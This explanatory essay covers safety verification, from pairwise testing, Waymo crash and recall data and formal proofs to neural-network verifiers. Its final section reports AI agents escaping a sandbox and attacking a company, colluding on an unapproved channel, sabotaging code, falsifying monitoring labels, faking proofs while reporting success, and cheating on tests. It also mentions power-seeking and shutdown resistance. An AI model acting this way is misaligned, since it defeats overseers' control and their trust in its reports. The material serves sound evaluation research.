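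Pairwise testing therefore assumes that a failure depends on at most two parameters, and that any test containing the right pair of values will trigger it. There is some reason to expect this of written software, since most logical expressions in the avionics software that Hayhurst and colleagues described had only one or two conditions. But a neuron can combine hundreds of inputs at once, so failure records from written software are weak evidence about a neural network.

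Suppose a network misses the runway only when the sun is low, the surface is wet and the aircraft approaches from the west. Forty tests could cover every pair of values but at most 4,800 of the 15,000 triples, or 32 percent, so they would probably miss this combination and all pass.

### What a filled cell leaves open

A cell counts as covered once a single test case falls inside it. Stefani and colleagues point out that this shows only that somebody tested the region, not that the component behaves correctly there. Even if the test passes, many other cases in the cell remain untested. A VerticalCAS cell is small, at about 30 feet of altitude by 200 feet per minute by one second. A cell defined as "late afternoon, light rain, wet asphalt" is much larger, since it includes every runway in the world and every pattern of puddles and reflections on it.

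Smaller bins reduce this variation but multiply the number of cells. Halving the width of every bin in the ten-parameter example would give 10¹⁰ cells, about a thousand times as many.

The cells also cover only the parameters that somebody listed. If nobody thought of fresh tyre marks, every cell can be full even though every image shows a clean runway. Requirements-based tests have the same weakness, because they check only the requirements that somebody wrote down.

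Test cases can also be too alike to count separately. The 1.97 million VerticalCAS rows fell into 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, an average of about 305 rows in each filled cell. Video frames have the same problem. By the zero-failure bound, 3,000 independent images without an error would support an error rate below one in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 3,000 images in 100 seconds, but because they all show the same runway in the same light, they are closer to one observation than to 3,000 independent ones.

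### Why a larger set of images may not help

Filling cells with whatever images are available is what statisticians call quota sampling. It ensures that rare conditions appear in the test set, but the images within each cell are not chosen at random. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that this undermines any accuracy figure calculated from the images.

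Let *N* be the number of images the network could meet in use and *n* the number in the test set. Let ρ be the correlation, over all *N* images, between an image's being in the test set and the network's being right about it. The mean squared error of the measured accuracy is then

E[ρ²] × (*N* − 1)/*n* × (1 − *n*/*N*) × σ²,

where σ² is the variance of correctness from image to image, which is at most 1/4. In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, and the error shrinks as *n* grows. If people photograph runways mostly in good weather, and the network does better in good weather, ρ is positive. The formula then multiplies ρ² by roughly *N*/*n*, which is enormous.

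For example, a billion test images out of a possible 10²⁰ are as informative as 1,000 random images only if ρ is no larger than about one in ten million. Nobody can check this from the test set, because ρ depends on the images missing from it. Without knowing ρ, the only guaranteed limit on the mean squared error is about 1/4, whether the set has a thousand images or a trillion. An error that large would make the measured accuracy meaningless. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey in which a non-random sample of 250,000 people was as informative as a random sample of ten.

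They conclude that measured accuracy is probably far from true accuracy, but the formula doesn't show this. A guaranteed limit too loose to be useful leaves a large error possible without making it likely. The experiments they cite are better evidence, because image classifiers did much worse on new test sets that researchers had assembled by the same process as the originals.

Goldman and Tsotsos allow an exception where a sample arises naturally from use. For example, a hospital could test a network on every X-ray it took in a year. If its X-rays change little from year to year, the result is a fair estimate of the network's performance at that hospital, but not at another, even one nearby.

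### Searching for failures automatically

Another approach is to search for the cells where a component fails instead of trying to test every cell. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) uses a language model for this search. People first write a list of categories with several options in each. The language model picks one option from every category, a tool turns the description into an image, and the network under test either passes or fails. A statistical model then updates its estimate of where failures are likely. In some runs, the statistical model also overrode the language model in about a tenth of the steps and selected the combination it estimated was most likely to fail.

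In the first experiment, the researchers trained digit-recognition networks on data with known gaps. The digits came in ten colours, making 100 combinations, and the researchers left out one digit, one colour or ten scattered combinations. The search found failures much faster when the failures followed a pattern, such as every cyan digit, than when they were scattered.

The second experiment used AirTrack, a system that detects other aircraft in camera images. Five categories (time of day, cloud, background, season and weather) gave 1,440 combinations. The search found failures faster than a version that chose its override tests at random. It also found many more failures when the statistical model could override the language model. The researchers generated the scenes with GPT-4o and added real aircraft tracks, so an engineer would still have to confirm any failure on real images.

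A failure found by the search is direct evidence of a problem, but a search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. If only one of the 1,440 combinations fails, a search that tries 100 at random will miss it 93 percent of the time. A search that follows patterns would do little better, because an isolated failure is not part of a pattern. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss failures unconnected to those it has already found. Even trying all 1,440 combinations would test only one or a few images of each, and only the conditions people had listed.

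The digit experiment suggests that one way to judge a search that finds no failures is to plant some and see whether the search finds them. This is fault injection applied to the test method. If the search reliably finds planted failures that cover a whole colour, then finding none in a real network is fair evidence that the network has no failures of that kind. It is poor evidence that the network has no scattered failures, which the same search was slower to find.

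A search that finds no failures also does not give a failure rate, because it selects tests by how likely they are to fail rather than by how often their conditions occur in use.

### How many miles without a death

Driving on public roads gives tests with the right frequencies, at least for the places where the cars drive. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves this way. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died, a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, showing a lower rate at 95 percent confidence takes

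ln(20) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Showing a clear improvement takes much longer. RAND estimated that demonstrating a rate 20 percent better than that of human drivers would take 5 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). That paper criticises RAND and two car-industry studies for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are only a few fatal crashes, and proposes a method for counts between zero and ten.

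When Kalra and Paddock wrote, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, nearly the 275 million they calculated. But their figure applies only if there are no deaths, and Waymo's main comparison does not count deaths separately from serious injuries. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Average human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so a comparison based on deaths alone is not yet very informative.

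Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide much clearer evidence. Waymo compares its crash record with police-reported crashes on the same types of road in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
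| Crashes with any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |

Luck is unlikely to explain the first row. If Waymo's true average over that distance were eight serious crashes, Waymo would have three or fewer only about 4 percent of the time, and eight is still far below 58.

The company made these calculations itself, but it publishes the underlying data and has had its method peer reviewed. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also concluded that the cars crash less often than people. Their *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles.

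The result applies to the conditions in which Waymo collected the data. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Even within the comparison, the rate of serious crashes among human drivers is almost four times as high in San Francisco (0.39 per million miles) as in Phoenix (0.10). Waymo also updated its software many times while collecting the data, so the latest version has driven far fewer than 271.3 million miles.

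### Driverless cars that passed stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and past children who were getting off. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. The regulator thought there had probably been other such incidents.

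Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included features to keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. The older features had not caused this behaviour before the update.

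Most of the 100 million miles therefore came from software that did not have this fault. Waymo rolled out the new release widely in mid-September, and the first event it later traced to the fault happened on 22 September. Over the next seven weeks or so, police issued 12 citations and the fleet would have driven about 14 million miles. At that rate, a million miles of ordinary test driving would have had a more than 40 percent chance of producing no citation. The behaviour was more common than the citations, because some events did not lead to one, but tests aimed at stopped school buses would still have been a far more efficient way to look for it.

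An ODD for city driving would surely list stopped school buses, and earlier versions may well have passed tests in that cell, but engineers would have had to repeat those tests on the August release. The result would also depend on which situations within the cell they tested, because the car drove on only when it judged that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

None of these events caused a collision, so they do not appear in the crash statistics. The cars could crash far less often than human drivers and still have a fault that put children at risk.

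Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars passed another school bus in Austin, Texas, for a different reason. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. A test of the driving software alone would not have included a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

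In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). The inquiry is open, and NHTSA has not yet said what caused the later incidents.

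The same month, Waymo issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. California had barred the cars from its freeways days before the recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so even a perfect record there would not have been evidence about closed freeway lanes.

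## Checking every case by proof or enumeration

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose a program calculates the absolute value of a whole number *x* by returning *x* if it is zero or more and −*x* otherwise. An engineer can prove that the result is never negative by considering two cases, which together include every whole number. If *x* is zero or more, the result is *x*, which is not negative. If *x* is below zero, the result is −*x*, which is positive. If a program has few enough possible inputs, a computer can check them all instead.

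A proof that an absolute-value function never returns a negative number can be valid for whole numbers of unlimited size, but the program can still return one. A signed 32-bit integer ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so it cannot represent 2,147,483,648. On most processors, negating −2,147,483,648 gives −2,147,483,648 again, and the function returns that negative number.

A proof about real software needs a model of the machine, which describes mathematically what its instructions do. It also needs a formal specification, which states the intended behaviour precisely enough to reason about. For a program that computes the absolute value of *x*, "the result is never negative" is a poor specification, because a program that always returns zero satisfies it. A better specification adds that the result must equal *x* or −*x*.

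Most proofs about software are too long for people to check, so they have to trust a program such as Lean or Rocq to do it. Such checkers can have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind that can let a checker accept a false proof.

### Replacing tests with proofs under DO-333

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers of airborne software use proofs as certification evidence. Joyce's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) explains that the supplement applies only when formal analysis replaces some testing. Developers may use formal analysis for a few objectives or as their main evidence for many. The analysis must be sound, meaning that it never asserts that a property is true when it is false (AbsInt, *Relation to safety standards*), but it may still raise false alarms.

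Structural coverage makes little sense when engineers use proof instead of testing to show that code meets a requirement, so DO-333 has alternative objectives. Developers have to show that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or extraneous code. They must still run some tests on the real hardware, because the proofs rely on a model of it.

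Proof can be much better than testing at finding extra code. Suppose the specification says that the spoilers deploy if, and only if, both main wheels carry weight or the wheels are spinning fast enough. The leftover bench-testing routine makes that statement false for one maintenance message, so the proof will fail even if nobody has thought of sending that message. However, the proof would succeed if the routine instead erased a maintenance log that no requirement mentioned.

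Proving a property of source code does not prove it of the executable program unless builders also show that compilation preserved the property. Military Embedded Systems describes a process for showing this with SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, which Boeing and Rockwell Collins prepared, can also help applicants and certifiers.

### Bugs in ordinary and verified compilers

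Compilers are a source of faults. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared their outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One release of GCC, a widely used compiler, got a comparison between 1 and 255 wrong.

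One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers have proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. It also exposed a gap in the machine model, which omitted the 16-bit limit on a certain offset in a PowerPC instruction. As a result, CompCert generated an offset of −44,432, which does not fit, and the assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected it.

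"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reports about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert, a C compiler with formally verified optimisation passes. The tests found no bugs in those passes, although they found bugs in the optimisation passes of every other compiler tested. This is strong evidence that the proof prevented real faults. The faults found in CompCert were in places where the proof's assumptions failed or the proof did not apply.

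Code coverage would have been a poor guide to Csmith's ability to find bugs. Csmith found 79 bugs in GCC, yet adding 10,000 of its random programs to GCC's own test suite raised line coverage only from 75.1 to 75.6 percent.

Regehr, a member of the Csmith team, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and found no errors. GCC and Clang also had no errors in the second run. A million programs compiled without error support an error rate below about three in a million, by the zero-failure bound, but only for programs like those Csmith generates. CompCert's proof covers every program in the part of C that the compiler accepts.

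### The falling cost of proofs

Until recently, few companies could afford such proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, an operating system core that had 8,700 lines of C in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

AI has greatly reduced the effort this takes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework. That is about half a person-year, even if both researchers worked every day. The comparison with seL4 is rough, because the two teams proved different things about different systems.

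The xv6 proof has 1.6 million lines, about 240 for every line of the kernel. Rocq checks these lines, so nobody has to read them, but people still have to read the final theorem. Under this theorem, for example, if a user types "echo hello world", the system can reply only with "hello world" or one of a list of errors. A system that never replied would also satisfy the theorem, and the theorem does not rule out one program leaking data to another.

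The proof is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't rely on the compiler, but it does rely on a model of the RISC-V processor. The researchers found a bug in that model and 11 in xv6. They checked the model by running short programs on an emulator, a simulated processor and a real circuit board, then proving that the model allowed each result they saw. The proof therefore still depends partly on testing, though the tests check the processor model rather than the kernel.

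Larger projects have followed. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs took 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) describes agents that wrote over three million lines to verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal.

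When proofs take less human work, mistakes in the specification matter relatively more. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, with a proof tool checking 49,280 claims. He estimates, from a single comparison, that this took 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable work by hand. In one program, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for encryption keys. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The mistake showed up when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with independently written software.

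An agent can also make a proof succeed by assuming what it was supposed to prove. One of Philipp's agents did this and reported success, but he caught it in review. An agent working on xv6 added an assumption that bypassed a bug it had not noticed. Assessors therefore need a list of every assumption behind a theorem, which proof checkers such as Rocq can produce.

Even a valid proof covers only part of the running system. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how random testing of a verified compression program exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code the program needs to run.

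### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

Engineers can also prove properties of neural networks with fixed weights. Consider again the network that computes an absolute value,

max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*),

and suppose that its output must not exceed 1.5 for any input between −1 and 1. A verifier can work out the range of each neuron's output from the range of inputs, then add the ranges together.

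| Inputs | First neuron's output | Second neuron's output | Bounds on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The first attempt fails because an upper bound of 2 does not prove that the output stays below 1.5. The bound is too loose because the calculation includes the case where both neurons output 1 at once, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1. If the verifier splits the input range at zero, it can show that the sum is at most 1 in each half, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

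A verifier can also find errors, such as this network's failure to level off at 5 as intended, but only if someone has specified the limit. If an engineer specifies that the output must never exceed 5 for inputs up to 10, the verifier can find a counterexample such as 8.

Splitting takes a lot of computation in larger networks. Each ReLU neuron can be on or off, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers use tighter bounds to rule out many combinations at once, and split only where necessary.

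### From Reluplex to the 2026 verification competition

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks, and applied it to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The prototype had 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network took five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scored five possible advisories. One property they checked was that, within certain ranges of distance and speed, a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

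The standard ACAS Xu benchmark has ten such properties and 186 combinations of network and property to check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each combination.

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108, and its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

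The networks ranged from about 100 to 138 million parameters, but the difficulty of a problem also depends on how much the inputs can vary. Some of the 18 problems for the largest network, which classifies photographs, allow only a single pixel to change.

Most of the image problems concern local robustness. The verifier has to prove that the network's answer stays the same whenever each pixel of a given image changes by no more than a small amount. The next table shows how often α,β-CROWN could prove this for networks trained to make such proofs possible. A change of 1/255 is one step on the usual scale of pixel brightness.

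| Image set | Largest change to each pixel | Correct on unchanged images | Proved correct for every allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

These proofs cover changes too small for most people to notice, and they hold for only some of the images in each test set. Each proof applies only to the neighbourhood of a particular image, so a photograph of the same scene taken one step to the left would almost certainly lie outside all of these neighbourhoods.

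The verifiers can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for an unfinished new tool. Some of the problems contain deliberately hidden counterexamples so that the organisers can catch a tool that wrongly claims a proof. In the longer term, they want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

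### Rounding differences between the model and the machine

Many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first and then adding the 1 gives 1. Two chips or software libraries that add a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore get slightly different outputs from the same network.

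This usually matters only when two possible answers have nearly equal scores, but a verifier searches for such cases. The competition organisers run every reported counterexample in one fixed software environment. If a counterexample violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported it gets its points, but the result does not count as evidence against another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that using one environment makes their decisions repeatable but cannot show what the network would do on other systems.

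For an aircraft, engineers could require a safety margin larger than the worst possible rounding error, or use a verifier that accounts for rounding. Either way, they need to know how the aircraft's own computer does the arithmetic.

### Safety Nets and exhaustive checking on a grid

The ACAS Xu properties cover only selected situations, so a network could satisfy all ten and still give bad advice elsewhere. However, a collision-avoidance network can have a complete specification, because its developers train it to reproduce a table that lists the best advice for each point on a grid of possible encounters. The network compresses this table, which is too large for current aircraft computers.

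Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, use the table as the specification and check every entry. They train the networks on the whole table, with no separate test data, because the aim is to memorise it. They then run the networks on every grid point and, wherever a network is wrong, store the correct advice in a list of exceptions. In flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

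They tried this on HCAS, which advises pilots to turn, and VCAS, the vertical system whose test coverage Stefani and colleagues measured.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points checked | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions stored, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
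| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

With the exceptions included, both systems agree with their tables at every grid point. This would be true even of much worse networks, which would only need a longer list of exceptions. A certifier therefore doesn't need to understand the weights or estimate how well the networks generalise, because there are no new grid points.

The memory savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X would need, but HCAS and VCAS are simplified versions with far fewer grid points. A plain list with one byte of advice per point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets use. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB. They present the work as a demonstration of the method, not as a size estimate for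 a certified system.

The guarantee also doesn't cover errors in the table. The table's developers calculated it from a simplified model of how aircraft move, and a Safety Net will reproduce any bad advice that resulted.

### Behaviour between the grid points

Real aircraft are almost never exactly on a grid point, and a network can be right at two neighbouring points but wrong between them. Suppose the correct output is 0 everywhere from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1, and the network computes

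10 max(0, *x* − 0.4) − 20 max(0, *x* − 0.5) + 10 max(0, *x* − 0.6).

Its output is 0 at both ends and 1 at *x* = 0.5, so it would pass a check at only the two ends. A finer grid would catch this error but could miss a narrower one.

Safety Nets avoid the problem by rounding each real encounter to the nearest grid point and running the network only at those points. This makes the system's behaviour predictable, but the advice may not suit the actual encounter. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At the maximum range of 56,000 feet, that shifts the other aircraft's position about 4,400 feet to one side. The original table-based systems instead interpolate between the scores at neighbouring points. Agreement at every grid point does not show which method gives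 safer advice between them.

An earlier version of Safety Nets, which Mathieu Damour and colleagues published in 2021, covered the space between grid points. They divided this space into boxes bounded by the table's grid values. For each box, a verifier calculated every piece of advice the network could give anywhere inside it and compared that advice with the table. If the verifier could not confirm that the two were consistent, the box went into the list of exceptions.

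In the example above, the box runs from 0 to 1. Interval bounds on the three neurons put the output between −10 and 10, so the verifier could not confirm that it is always 0, and the system would use the table there. Bounds that are too loose might also make a box an exception even if the network is correct there, which wastes some memory but is safe.

The box method gives a stronger guarantee but requires much more computation for each case. Damour and colleagues limited their study to 304,000 boxes with fixed aircraft speeds and a single value for the time to closest approach. When the corners of a box have different advice, somebody also has to decide what counts as consistent, because the table has no entries for points between them.

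### Tasks without a formal specification

A formal specification for recognising pedestrians would have to state, for every possible arrangement of pixels, whether it shows a pedestrian. Developers use neural networks for this task because nobody knows how to write such a specification.

Local robustness is a common but weak substitute for a full specification. It requires a network's output to stay the same for images close to a given one, and a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image meets this requirement. Verifiers normally start from images that people have labelled, which rules out that network but leaves the correct output unspecified for images that aren't close to a labelled one.

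Another approach is to describe images by the scenes that produce them. One of the competition's benchmarks uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Its developers joined this network to a second one that generates runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other variations. A verifier can then check every position and heading within a range, instead of only images close to one photograph. But the proof applies only to images that the second network can generate, so it does not cover a runway with fresh tyre marks if that network never draws them.

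## Testing general-purpose AI models for rare behaviour

A network that finds runways takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer. A large language model accepts any text and, when run as an agent with tools, can do most things a person can do at a computer. Nobody can list all the conditions in which people will use it, so engineers cannot divide them into cells and count the empty ones. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of only 100 tokens.

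The possible actions are just as hard to list. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Testers can look for this behaviour now that they know about it.

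General-purpose models also have no complete specification. Developers publish principles for how their models should behave, but these leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a July 2026 report on frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. Almost everyone would call the sabotage unintended behaviour, but people could reasonably disagree about coaching whistleblowers.

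### One in a million

Even behaviour that everyone agrees is wrong can be too rare to show up in tests. The table assumes that tests are a random sample of real use. Its last column comes from the zero-failure bound.

| True rate of the behaviour | Chance that 10,000 tests miss it | Expected cases in a billion uses | Clean tests needed to rule out this rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
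| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 1 | 3 billion |

Language models already handle billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A behaviour that 10,000 tests would almost certainly miss could therefore occur 1,000 times in less than a day.

If a single case would be a catastrophe, the acceptable rate is far lower. For a 95 percent chance of no cases in a billion uses, the rate has to be below about one in 20 billion. Showing that with 95 percent confidence would take about 58 billion tests with no cases.

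### Judging what an agent did

A large AI company can run millions of tests, but somebody or something also has to decide whether each result is acceptable. For an agent, that means reading a long record of its reasoning and actions. Developers usually give this job to another AI model, which makes mistakes.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to find cheating in its evaluations and checked the monitor against examples that people had identified. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly warns that its cheating figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

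The choice of oracle and test conditions can greatly change the measured rate of a behaviour. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of successful runs involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. NIST had found cheating in 0.3 percent of its logs from the same benchmark.

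These two percentages are not directly comparable, because Kouremetis divided by successful runs and NIST by all logs. The models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5 percent of the time but solved the exercise honestly only 26.1 percent of the time, so they succeeded by cheating in about 15 percent of all runs. That is about 50 times NIST's figure. The two studies used different models and conditions, which may explain part of the gap.

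### Forecasting from smaller samples

Jones and colleagues tried to predict behaviour that is too rare to show up in a test. A language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same query, so a harmful query that it refuses in one test might still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. It contains more information than a single pass or fail, and they can estimate it by sampling many answers or, for a specific answer, calculate it from the probabilities the model gives each token.

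Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that for large *n* it roughly follows

−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*⁻ᵏ,

where *c* and *k* are constants for a particular model, behaviour and type of query. They estimate these constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, then extend the curve to larger numbers of queries.

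Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. If every tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent in this way, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the most dangerous in 100,000 will have one of 10⁻¹, or one in ten. A tester could make this forecast from 1,000 queries without having seen the behaviour.

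In the main experiment, the researchers tested requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, and compared the forecasts with the results for much larger sets. The baseline was a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest.

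| What they forecast | Average error of their method | Average error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen danger level (from 1,000 queries) | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

An average error of a factor of 50 can be small in absolute terms when the probabilities are tiny, as many of these were. The average absolute errors in the first row were below 0.02, and 72 percent of the forecasts in that row were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. That row's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline.

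The method also worked fairly well on misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting a shutdown. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions while varying the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). When no system prompt in the test set had made the model choose the bad option, the method's forecasts of the highest probability of that choice in the larger set were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools.

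The larger query sets used to check the forecasts were at most 1,000 times the size of the test sets, because generating billions of queries would have cost too much. Forecasting a billion uses from 10,000 tests means extending the curve by a factor of 100,000. The experiments also used Claude models that are now well out of date.

### When testing and use differ

The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Ladkin and Littlewood insisted on this condition for ordinary software too. It is much harder to meet for a product that people keep using in new ways.

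Suppose an agent misbehaves in one of every 1,000 tasks that give it access to a company's email, and never in other tasks. If email tasks make up one in 1,000 of its real uses, the overall rate is one in a million. If the test set contains no email tasks, every task in it has zero probability of eliciting the misbehaviour, so a forecast based on it would not predict any, however many non-email tasks the testers add.

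Jones and colleagues did not study such differences. They suggest building test sets from past use or a small public trial, but note that attackers adapt to a model and that users try new things as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour from simulations of how the company's staff use its coding agent. These simulations should be closer to real use than invented scenarios, although customers may use the agent differently.

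A model's behaviour can also depend on what other agents are doing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A developer who tested the agents one at a time could measure something like the lower rate and underestimate how often they would cheat when a customer ran them in teams.

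### Models that recognise a test

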